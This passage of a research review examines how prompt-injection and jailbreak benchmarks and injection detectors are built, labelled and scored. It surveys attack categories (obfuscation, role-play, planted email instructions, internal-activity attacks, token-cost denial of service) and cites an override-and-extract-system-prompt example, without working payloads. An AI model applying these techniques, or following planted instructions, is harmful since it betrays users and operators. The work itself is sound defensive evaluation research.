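- *Indirect injection* would fail if the model always knew which text came from the developer, the user or an outside source.
- *Model internals* covers attacks on the calculations inside the model, such as altering its internal activity while it writes an answer.

Iyer and colleagues placed each benchmark in the matrix by reading its documentation, matching each attack method to a leaf of their taxonomy and looking up the leaf's cell. They counted a cell as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark had one to four methods. In the table, the numbers are leaves, and the letters stand for HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

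| Goal | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78, H in part | 108, H | 125, H | 53, H in part | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack a system or tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, I and A | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, I and A | 13 |
| Disrupt a service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench tests only whether a model produces harmful content. Most of its attack methods either search automatically for strings of tokens, as GCG does, or use another model to write a persuasive prompt. InjecAgent combines 17 ordinary user tasks with 30 harmful actions (510 cases) and with 32 data thefts (544 cases). AgentDojo has four simulated workplaces and uses five phrasings for the instructions it plants.

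The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25 per cent. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench covers only in part, they cover 4, or 17 per cent. Iyer and colleagues mapped three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, but these all test jailbreaks by obfuscation or persuasion and cover no additional cells.

None of the six benchmarks covers anything in the bottom row or the last column, which together contain 53 leaves. Some of the missing attacks are powerful. OverThink made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, which cost money, while their answers stayed correct. ThinkTrap reduced a service to 1 per cent of its capacity with five requests a minute. In the last column, an attack that altered a small model's internal activity cut its refusals of harmful requests from 82 to 2 per cent.

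These six benchmarks do seem to leave out service disruption, but other benchmarks may cover it. Iyer and colleagues' evidence includes BenchOverflow, a 2026 study that measures how much excess output plain-text prompts can cause. Judging by its title, it is a benchmark for the kind of attack they found missing, but they did not audit it.

Whether benchmarks leave out attacks on model internals depends on what counts as covering an attack. AdvBench and HarmBench supply lists of harmful requests on which researchers can test their own methods. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that suppresses the tokens a model uses to refuse, which succeeded 96 per cent of the time on AdvBench's requests, compared with 69 per cent for GCG. AdvBench doesn't include this method, but researchers can evidently use the benchmark to measure how well it works.

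### 25 per cent or 81 per cent?

The 25 per cent figure gives every cell the same weight, even though one cell contains 125 leaves and another contains 1. Counting the leaves in the covered cells gives a very different answer:

(78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) ÷ 507 = 409 ÷ 507 = 80.7 per cent

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge the 81 per cent figure, which they round to 80, but reject it. They argue that counting leaves confuses how much researchers have studied a threat with how much it matters. Service disruption has few leaves because few people have studied it, and a company worried about the cost of runaway requests gains nothing from another hundred tests of disguised text. This is a good objection to the 81 per cent, but equal weights have a similar problem. They imply that disrupting a service through obfuscation, which has one leaf, matters as much as bypassing safety training through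 obfuscation, although nobody has measured whether it does.

The 81 per cent figure is also generous to benchmarks because it counts every leaf in a cell as covered if a benchmark tests any of them. HarmBench has 18 methods, and the four cells it covers contain 364 leaves. If each method matches one leaf, HarmBench directly tests at most 5 per cent of those leaves.

Redrawing the matrix changes the result too, even though the benchmarks stay the same:

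| How coverage is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 6 of 24 cells | 25% |
| Original matrix, without partly covered cells | 4 of 24 cells | 17% |
| Service disruption split into three goals | 6 of 36 cells | 17% |
| Hijacking and stealing information merged | 5 of 18 cells | 28% |
| Bypassing safety training split into two kinds of harmful content | 10 of 30 cells | 33% |
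| Leaves, without partly covered cells | 278 of 507 leaves | 55% |
| All leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 leaves | 81% |

The row with 10 covered cells is based on the assumption that HarmBench tests both kinds of content with all four of its techniques. If that assumption is right, the row contradicts Iyer and colleagues' claim that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage. Splitting a row that the benchmarks mostly cover raises the percentage, while splitting one they mostly miss lowers it.

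They are right that regrouping the techniques would not produce a test of service disruption. That finding is much more useful than any of the percentages because readers can check it against the benchmarks without accepting the rest of the matrix.

### Shared cells and an empty one

HarmBench shares no cells with InjecAgent or AgentDojo, but those two cover exactly the same two cells, so Iyer and colleagues' claim that their three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells" is only partly true. The three additional benchmarks also share cells with HarmBench. The audited benchmarks therefore form two clusters, one for jailbreaks and one for planted instructions that make an agent act. Iyer and colleagues' own mapping implies that several benchmarks could cross-check another's area, although the paper concludes that none can.

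Iyer and colleagues mark stealing information through indirect injection as covered by both agent benchmarks, yet the cell has no leaves and they describe it as a gap in the literature. InjecAgent alone has 544 cases of this attack.

The contradiction seems to come from using two procedures. They used one to place the leaves in cells, but placed the agent benchmarks' attacks directly by goal and delivery route because those attacks didn't match individual leaves. The same attacks may well belong under hijacking in their taxonomy, because an agent usually has to act to send data to a thief. If the benchmarks' attacks had been placed in that cell with the leaves, coverage would fall to 5 of 24 cells, or 21 per cent. Either procedure would be defensible if used throughout.

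### The same benchmarks, sorted by how the text is built

Damianakis and Psounis examined the attack texts in 13 benchmarks and counted how many of their own six classes each benchmark used. They counted a class if it appeared in at least 5 per cent of the benchmark's templates.

By this measure, the agent benchmarks that developers commonly use to test defences cover two to four of the six attack classes. InjecAgent and ASB, a large set of attacks on tool-using agents, cover two each. AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn cover four. All of these benchmarks include plain commands and text that imitates a trusted source, but none includes attacks that place the model in a fictional scenario. Only two benchmarks cover all six classes with genuine injections, and both are small, with 154 and 20 templates. A third covers all six only if its 20 jailbreaks are counted.

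A class meets the 5 per cent threshold more easily in a small benchmark. AgentDyn has 11 templates, so one example is enough for a class to count. In BrowseSafe, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, a class needs 54 examples. Only one of InjecAgent's 105 templates restricts the model's response. That is less than 1 per cent, so the class doesn't count.

Both audits included InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but they describe them quite differently:

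| Benchmark | Iyer and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Hijacking and stealing information, through indirect injection | Plain instructions in every template; spoofed sources in 20% |
| AgentDojo | The same two cells | Plain instructions in every template; spoofed sources in 94%, social engineering in 89% and obfuscation in 8% |
| HarmBench | Bypassing safety training, through four techniques | Not included, because it tests jailbreaks |

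Iyer and colleagues classify the two agent benchmarks identically. Their matrix has columns for persuasion and obfuscation, but they assign each attack to only one column and put anything planted in outside data under indirect injection. A planted email that begs for help therefore goes in the same cell as one that simply gives an order.

PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, separates those emails but does not classify them by what they ask for. It therefore cannot show that InjecAgent tests data theft and harmful actions separately, or that neither benchmark tests service disruption. A benchmark with examples of all six classes would count as complete even if every attack had the same goal. The audits all find that each agent benchmark is narrow, but they report different gaps because each audit can only find gaps in the dimensions its own taxonomy covers.

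### What people tried against a working defence

The benchmarks look narrowest when compared with LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the competition in which participants wrote emails intended to make an email assistant send a message to an outside address. Participants knew which defence they faced and received feedback after every attempt. On some levels the assistant always read the attacker's email, while on others its search software first had to select the email from a mailbox. Over two rounds, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 different prompts. Before the second round, the organisers improved the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks.

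Obfuscation appeared in 69 per cent of the 4,000 competition templates that Damianakis and Psounis sampled, but in only 5 per cent of the 4,663 templates from the benchmarks. Correcting both figures against the first author's labels gives 63.2 and 4.6 per cent, so labelling errors explain little of the difference. Text that imitated a trusted source was also more common in the competition templates (76 per cent) than in the benchmark templates (35 per cent).

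The benchmark average depends heavily on ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the templates by combining 400 tool names with only five wrappers. Almost none of these templates use obfuscation or social engineering. Without ASB, the share of templates that use obfuscation rises from 5 to about 9 per cent, still far below the competition's share. The share that use social engineering rises from 29 to about 52 per cent, much closer to the competition's 67 per cent, and BrowseSafe exceeds the competition at 82 per cent. The claim that benchmarks contain too little obfuscation is therefore well supported, but the same claim about social engineering depends mostly on how many times one counts each ASB wrapper.

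The competition figures also count attempts, most of which failed. In Damianakis and Psounis's collection, 2,027 of the 148,514 distinct submissions (1.4 per cent) achieved their goal. The sample comes from part of the first round and over-represents emails that triggered the sending tool. Participants may have used obfuscation because the defences caught plain text, but its popularity doesn't show that it worked better.

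Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed injection incidents and found obfuscation in one, or two if a documented variant counts. They warn that the set is small and favours systems connected to tools, but by this comparison the benchmarks' low share of obfuscation looks fairly realistic. Benchmark designers have to decide whether to represent known incidents or what a determined attacker would try, and they cannot settle that with a list of attack classes.

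Abdelnabi and colleagues provide better evidence that the benchmarks' narrowness matters. They ran the competition's attacks on models that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded 32 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with less than 5 per cent on earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo. For GPT-5, the rates were about 23 per cent and at most 0.2 per cent. The tests differ in their tasks as well as their attacks, so obfuscation cannot explain the whole gap. But low scores on the older benchmarks were clearly a poor guide to how these models would handle emails written by people trying to beat a defence.

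Adding LLMail-Inject to Iyer and colleagues' audit would probably not increase coverage. Most LLMail-Inject levels involve hijacking a tool through indirect injection, and the hardest also involves stealing a figure from another email. InjecAgent and AgentDojo already cover the matrix cells for both attacks. A cell counts as fully covered even when a model resists the benchmark's templates but fails against human-written attacks of the same type.

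Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gaps in older benchmarks to their small, fixed sets of attacks. These sets typically contain 100 to 1,000 examples that vary the setting and tools but reuse the same few templates. Adding a category to the taxonomy would not fix this if benchmark designers filled it with just one more template.

### A benchmark built from a taxonomy

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a useful test case because its taxonomy predates it. Version 0.7 of the taxonomy has eight categories, divided into 17 leaves. In October 2026, MLCommons released the first full benchmark based on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) implements 12 published attacks, with at least one from each category.

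They began with 264 plain harmful requests, called seeds, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. To find the seeds, they tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept prompts that got at least two unsafe answers and preferred those that most models answered safely. Two people then chose the ones that would be easiest to turn into jailbreaks. Eight open-weight models answered the seeds, both as written and after an attack had transformed them.

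This design separates the effect of the jailbreak from the model's ordinary failures. Maple and colleagues call the difference the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain seeds − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent, so the average gap was

88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points.

An attack success rate of 18.65 per cent, reported alone, would give jailbreaks the credit for many failures that happened without them.

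Results varied widely around the averages. For violent crime, unsafe responses rose from 1.56 per cent (3 of 192) to 16.67 per cent, while for sexual content they fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, although one of them had helped to create an attack, which may have inflated its result. An earlier version of the benchmark reported an average gap of 19.8 points for text models. The fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge have all changed.

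Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreak attempts than without them. They may have recognised a jailbreak's style and refused, or failed to interpret the disguised request. The judge may also have failed to interpret a disguised answer. Maple and colleagues cannot tell which of these happened.

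The judge is a serious weakness. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent even if every response were safe, and the reported rates are far lower. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most in the benchmark. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

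Even so, the taxonomy allowed Maple and colleagues to report results by type of attack. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, did so 32.8 per cent of the time. The rates for encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording were all between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent.

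It also made an omission visible. Maple and colleagues dropped one of the 12 attacks from the results because the automated judge could not evaluate it properly. It was the only attack in the category for content framing and deception, so the results cover seven of the eight categories. A list of the 11 remaining attacks would not have shown that a category was missing. Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, so the results cover at most 11 of the 17 leaves. However, MLCommons keeps the attacks secret to discourage misuse and to stop developers training their models on them, so only authorised reviewers can check which leaf each attack belongs to.

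The MLCommons taxonomy includes only single text prompts from someone who cannot see inside the model. The benchmark has no multi-turn conversations, images, agents, attempts to extract system prompts or attacks on training data. Even if MLCommons tested all 17 leaves of its taxonomy, it would probably add no cells to the total covered in Iyer and colleagues' matrix, because the benchmark would fit within the cells for bypassing safety training that HarmBench already occupies.

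### Why the gaps are there

Iyer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers "gravitate toward the most visible attack modalities". This is plausible, but they inferred it from the benchmarks without asking the designers. Their matrix could not have influenced the three main benchmarks, which came out in 2024, two years before it. The sources give reasons for some of the gaps, and most of these reasons have little to do with categories.

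| What is missing | Likely reason | Role of taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Service disruption, in six benchmarks | They score what a model writes, not its cost or speed | Small, since the category already existed |
| Attacks on model internals, in the same six | Testers need access to the inside of the model | Small |
| Varied attack texts, in agent benchmarks | Designers reused a few fixed templates | Possible, if they sorted attacks only by goal or route |
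| Many different goals, in LLMail-Inject | One goal kept the levels comparable and success easy to check | Small |
| Content framing, in the MLCommons results | The judge could not score the attack | None, since the taxonomy required it |
| Closed models, in the MLCommons benchmark | Terms of service and the need to keep prompts private | None |
| Planted requests for harmful content, in six benchmarks | The attack combines two kinds of test | Plausibly large |

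Service disruption is strong evidence against blaming taxonomies. STRIDE includes denial of service, and NIST lists stopping a system from working among four main attacker goals, so benchmark designers had a category for it but lacked a way to score it. A test that only checks whether an answer is harmful would record OverThink as a failed attack, because the answer is harmless and even correct. Detecting the attack requires measuring tokens, time and money. Iyer and colleagues also distinguish gaps that designers could fill by adding attacks from those that require new measurements.

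The history of obfuscation also suggests that naming a technique isn't enough to get it into benchmarks. The organisers of HackAPrompt listed obfuscation among their techniques in 2023, but the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis examined, many of them more recent, contain little of it.

Ease of scoring also affected the design of LLMail-Inject. Abdelnabi and colleagues wanted an attack that software could check, and a call to an email tool with the right address and text met that need. They also kept to one main goal so that they would collect enough attacks for each of 64 combinations of level, model and defence. That choice limited the dataset to a narrow range of tasks, which they list among its limitations.

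Benchmarks can omit parts of their planned design for practical reasons. Maple and colleagues planned to test ten models but lost two when the company hosting them changed its service. They also excluded specialised advice, one of the 12 hazards in MLCommons's safety standard, because the standard mostly requires a disclaimer for it, and someone who jailbreaks a model has already decided to ignore disclaimers. That exclusion is reasonable, but an audit that counted hazards would still show it as a gap.

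Taxonomies may do more to help designers fill gaps than to cause them. Iyer and colleagues used one empty cell, service disruption by instruction, to plan a new benchmark. They gathered published attacks that matched the cell's 13 leaves and listed what a tester would have to measure. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model sort successful attacks from the competition's second round into 12 families, then used the list to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The taxonomy was usable for generating attacks, but it isn't clear how much it helped, because there was no comparison set written without one.

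The best candidate for a gap caused by taxonomy is the planted request, in which text on a web page gets a model to write harmful content. None of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited tests it. People who build jailbreak benchmarks usually start from requests that a user types, and people who build injection benchmarks usually look for unwanted actions. Planted requests for harmful content would go untested if each group regards them as the other's subject. But the gap could also appear without any confusion over terms, because such a test is harder to build. It needs both a simulated application and a judge of harmful text. TaskTracker, a dataset in Damianakis and Psounis's collection that Iyer and colleagues did not audit, does plant harmful requests in the material a model reads.

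## Do mismatched labels distort the scores of attack detectors?

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo test whether an attack works on a model. A test of a detector only compares the detector's verdict on each input with the input's label, so the attack doesn't have to work. The share of attacks the detector flags is its *recall*, and the share of benign inputs it flags is its *false-positive rate*. Both depend on what the labeller counted as an attack.

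### Datasets with different ideas of "malicious"

Researchers often assemble a test set by combining public datasets, which can put different kinds of input under the same label. "Malicious" may refer to plain requests for harmful content in one dataset, role-play jailbreaks in another, typed orders to ignore earlier instructions in a third, and instructions planted in emails in a fourth.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) takes more than 9,000 injections from three public datasets (SPML, Qualifire and deepset), keeps their original labels, and adds variants written by an LLM. Role-play attacks make up 15 per cent of its injections, although many of these might count only as jailbreaks elsewhere. Two annotators sorted a sample of 150 injections into the benchmark's six types and agreed on 81 per cent, but this check did not test whether the prompts were injections at all.

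In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on a pool of AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, with a single "adversarial" class. That class combines AdvBench's harmful requests with deepset's attempts to override instructions, so a detector has to learn both as the same category.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower rule. It counts a prompt as an attack only if the prompt contains instructions that someone has inserted into the data an application is processing. A message typed to an ordinary chatbot is benign, even if it is malicious in some other way, because there is no application prompt to override. The paper criticises some existing detectors for conflating jailbreaks with injections. However, Jacob and colleagues also removed toxic content from the chat logs in their test set, which probably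 removed many of the jailbreaks that their rule would have labelled benign.

The same dataset can mean different things in different studies. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets, several of which also appear in the other pools. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) uses only some of the attacks in BIPIA, an indirect injection benchmark.

| Dataset | Study | What the study takes the attacks to be |
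|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Fomin | Direct harmful requests |
| AdvBench | Akinrele and Gowda | Jailbreak-style prompts |
| Qualifire | Fomin | Jailbreaks and role-play |
| Qualifire | Shire and Kim; Akinrele and Gowda | Prompt injections |
| BIPIA | Fomin | Instructions planted in emails, code and tables |
| BIPIA | Biswas | Instructions planted in emails and tables, except harmless tasks such as recommending a book |

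Biswas left out the harmless tasks because a detector is arguably right to let them through. But they are injections under the working definition, for the same reason that the tea page is.

### How the choice changes a score

Suppose a test set contains 300 prompts that override an application's instructions, 300 jailbreaks that override no instructions, and 400 benign prompts. A detector flags 90 per cent of the overrides (270), 30 per cent of the jailbreaks (90) and 2 per cent of the benign prompts (8).

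| What counts as an attack | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 270 ÷ 300 = 90% | (90 + 8) ÷ 700 = 14% |
| Overrides and jailbreaks | 360 ÷ 600 = 60% | 8 ÷ 400 = 2% |
| Jailbreaks only | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% | (270 + 8) ÷ 700 = 40% |

The detector flags the same 368 prompts in every row. A company that wanted to block only overrides might reject it for too many false alarms, while one that wanted to block both kinds of attack might reject it for missing too many attacks.

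The choice of which attacks count can also change which detector scores better. A second detector might flag 60 per cent of the overrides, 80 per cent of the jailbreaks and 2 per cent of the benign prompts. If both kinds of attack count, its recall is higher than the first detector's, at 70 per cent against 60, and its false-positive rate is the same. If only overrides count, it does worse than the first on both measures, with a recall of 60 per cent and a false-positive rate of 35 per cent.

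Even with an agreed definition, recall depends on the mix of attacks. If overrides and jailbreaks both count as attacks but the set contains 500 overrides and 100 jailbreaks, the original detector's recall rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

### Meta's two versions of Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard shows how a detector's labels can change. The model card for the original version, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), lists three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. "Injection" covered any out-of-place command or instruction addressed to an LLM. "Jailbreak" covered explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training.

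Meta recommended filtering users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users may reasonably give an application all sorts of instructions. There is little reason for a web page to contain instructions for an LLM, so developers could filter outside material using both attack labels.

Prompt Guard's labels don't match the usual division between jailbreaks and injections. Meta's example of a jailbreak is a prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt. Most of the surveys would call this an injection or put it in a category of its own. Prompt Guard was also supposed to label a planted instruction a jailbreak if it used a jailbreaking technique.

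Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it found the category "too broad to be useful".

The change affects cases like the tea page. For the original version, Meta's example of an injection was a request to recommend one product over all others, which is almost exactly what the colleague wrote. Under the new definition, the tea page may well be benign, because it doesn't explicitly tell the model to disregard anything. The new definition also excludes plain requests for harmful content.

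A developer could easily miss this because the product page, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, confirms that the injection label is gone but still describes the detector as catching both injections and jailbreaks. The page's definition of injection covers any use of untrusted data to make a model carry out unintended instructions, even without an explicit override.

Because most traffic is harmless, testers often set a detector's threshold so that it flags only 1 per cent of benign inputs, and then measure its recall. Meta reports that recall at this setting, on its private test of English jailbreaks, rose from 21.2 per cent for the old version to 97.5 per cent for the larger of the two new models. According to the card in hipocap's copy, the improvement came from a new training method. The test consisted of direct jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence of how well the new model detects the planted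 instructions that the dropped label had covered.

### Scores that depend on the label

Jacob and colleagues found that the original Prompt Guard had a recall of 12.8 per cent at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, whereas Meta had reported 71 per cent at the same false-positive rate. They took this gap as a warning about detectors whose published results look acceptable.

However, Meta counted an indirect injection as detected if Prompt Guard gave it either attack label, whereas Jacob and colleagues counted only the injection label. Some of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' test tell the model to forget its previous task, which could make them jailbreaks under Meta's rules. The test might therefore have counted a correct jailbreak label as a miss. This is probably the clearest case of mismatched labels affecting a published score.

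How much the mismatched labels affected the score is unknown, because the tests also used different attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) added Prompt Guard's injection and jailbreak scores together and still found recall of only 9.5 per cent on AgentDojo attacks and 36 per cent on BIPIA, again with 1 per cent false positives. So the detector can do badly even when both labels count. Rescoring it on the PromptShield data with both labels would show how much of the gap comes from the labels, and whether counting both adds false positives.

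Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of only 36.9 per cent on PIDS-Bench. Shire and Kim describe it as a general safety classifier, broader than an injection detector, and present its result as a test of whether such training carries over to detecting injections. This seems to conflict with the model card, which gives it a narrower purpose. In PIDS-Bench, 24 per cent of the injections build a false context "without an explicit override" and 15 per cent are role-play attacks. Many of these may be attacks that Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to catch.

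It is possible to put a limit on how much this matters. If the test set has the same mix as the whole benchmark, and Prompt Guard 2 missed every attack of these two types, leaving them out would raise its recall to

36.9 ÷ (100 − 24 − 15) = 60 per cent.

If the detector caught some of them, the increase would be smaller. The definition could explain much of the low score, but the detector would still have missed at least two-fifths of the remaining attacks.

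Fomin's results for three released detectors resemble the invented example. Llama Guard is another Meta classifier, built to detect harmful content, and ProtectAI v2 is built to detect prompt injection. The table shows the percentage of each kind of input that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Planted instructions | Password extraction | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
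| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 4.2 |

ProtectAI v2 flagged none of the harmful requests, which is a complete failure if these count as attacks but a perfect result if only injections do. Prompt Guard 2's flags on harmful requests raise its recall in Fomin's test, but most of them are false positives by Meta's definition. The two scores of 100 per cent are hard to interpret because the detectors may have reacted to the system prompt, which is the same for every password prompt in Fomin's data and tells the model to keep a secret.

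Even within one dataset, a detector's recall can depend on which planted instructions count as attacks. In Biswas's test on BIPIA, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 47 of 60 planted scams and pieces of misinformation (78 per cent), but only 46 of 150 planted instructions that changed the form of the output, for example by translating or encoding it (31 per cent). Its recall across both groups was 44 per cent. Adding the harmless tasks that Biswas left out could change that figure.

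### What happens when a whole dataset is new

Mismatched labels could also affect how well a detector appears to generalise. Fomin trained classifiers to recognise attacks from an LLM's internal activity as it read each prompt. The study used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious.

Researchers usually test such a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the pool at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn.

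The main measure was *AUC*, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the main LLM, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 when the classifier was tested on a new dataset. Across four LLMs, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Different definitions of an attack could lower a classifier's accuracy on datasets it was not trained on. A classifier trained on several datasets learns roughly the definition of an attack used to label them. If a new dataset was labelled using a different definition, some of the classifier's answers will be scored as errors even though they fit the definition it learned. On jayavibhav, a mixed dataset of attacks and benign prompts, accuracy was 94.5 per cent when the classifier had trained on examples from the same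 source and 69.1 per cent when it had not. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, accuracy hardly changed (97.9 and 96.7 per cent).

But an unfamiliar style could have the same effect. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6 per cent of the time, or 89.1 per cent with the same kind of input that the attack classifier used. This isn't surprising, since business emails look nothing like records of tool calls. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier that recognises the source can label those prompts correctly without detecting an attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because five datasets with a more even mix still had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUC barely changed, and Fomin doesn't claim that such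 shortcuts cause the gap.

The make-up of the pool suggests that definitions aren't the main cause either. BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail-Inject and the password prompts supply about 35,000 of the 49,000 attacks (72 per cent), and all of them are prompt injections by the working definition. Accuracy on these datasets, when each was new to the classifier, still ranged from 63.1 per cent for BIPIA to 98.9 per cent for InjecAgent. With a smaller LLM, accuracy on InjecAgent fell to zero, although the labels were the same. AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain plain harmful requests, supply less than 2 per cent of the attacks, so counting them can hardly affect the overall figure.

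Fomin also left out whole categories of data instead of single datasets. This can show whether examples of the same kind of attack from other sources had helped.

| Category tested | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Planted instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

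AUC fell by a further 2.8 points overall, much less than the 8.4 points lost by leaving out single datasets. The drop was large for harmful requests. A classifier trained on the other attacks missed more than half of them, which is some evidence that they don't belong under the same label as the rest. Fomin's explanation, which is compatible with this one, is that AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activity in the LLM, so each is good training for the other.

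The small changes for jailbreaks and planted instructions are harder to interpret because several mixed datasets containing jailbreaks and overrides apparently stayed in the training data throughout. The classifier may therefore have seen many similar attacks even when their category was supposedly missing.

### Training on the test

Overlap between training and test data can raise a score even when the labels agree. Meta reported that the original Prompt Guard caught 99.5 per cent of injections from the same sources as its training data, but 71.4 per cent of indirect injections from a separate dataset.

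Liu looked for overlap in fifteen detectors that other people had released, testing them on BIPIA and on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For the agent benchmarks, Liu ran each sequence of tool calls with and without a planted attack, and labelled an output as injected if the attack had changed it. This mechanical rule leaves little room for different interpretations of "injection".

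The rankings still changed a lot between benchmarks. Liu compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo, with its threshold set to give 1 per cent false positives on each benchmark.

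PIGuard probably did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Training on an attack's wording alone seems to have mattered much less. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. It caught 52.1 per cent of those attacks and 55.8 per cent of the others. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs that resembled an agent's, came first on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs with the same form as their training data.

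This is good evidence that rankings can change without a disagreement over what an injection is, but Liu could check the training data of only two detectors, and the search found only exact copies. The comparison between BIPIA and AgentDojo also involves some differences in labelling policy. Every AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent take a consequential action, while BIPIA also includes attacks that ask for an unrelated task or change how the model answers. Biswas and Liu would disagree about whether some of these belong in a test.

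Other comparisons make the causes even harder to separate. Akinrele and Gowda found that larger language-based classifiers did best on a test of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, while a simple word-counting method was unexpectedly competitive on a test of injections and benign prompts that contained suspicious words. The two tests differed in the kind of attack, the kind of benign prompt and the source of the data, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

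### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies kept the same prompts and changed only the definitions of an attack. A researcher could do this with a deduplicated sample from an existing pool. Several coders would see each prompt's setting but not its source dataset, and would decide separately whether it was an injection and whether it was a jailbreak under the working definitions.

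The easiest test would use existing detectors. A researcher would run each one once, then calculate its recall and false-positive rate with the original labels and again when counting only overrides as attacks, only jailbreaks, or both. Since the detector's decisions would stay the same, any change in its scores would come from the labels.

To study generalisation, the researcher would train one classifier on the original labels and another on the new ones, then test both by cross-validation and on new datasets, as Fomin did. If the gap between the cross-validation and new-dataset scores was 8 points with the original labels and 6 with the new ones, relabelling would have removed 2 points. The other 6 would need a different explanation, such as style. To test whether style explains them, the researcher could rewrite all the prompts in a common format until a classifier could no longer identify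 which dataset they came from, then measure the gap again. The coders would have to check that the rewritten attacks were still attacks.

Relabelling would also correct ordinary mistakes. To separate these from differences of definition, the coders could first label each dataset by its own author's definition, where one exists, and count disagreements with the published labels as errors. The coders would also disagree with each other. If replacing one coder's labels with another's changed a detector's recall by 5 points, a 2-point change after relabelling would not be enough evidence that the definitions were responsible.

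## Do mismatched definitions make defence claims incomparable?

Besides using detectors, developers defend against attacks by retraining models, rewriting prompts and restricting what an agent may do. They usually report how far these other defences lower the attack success rate (ASR). Mismatched definitions can affect that figure, but so can many other things, including how many times the attacker tries and who judges the result.

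### When two success rates can be compared

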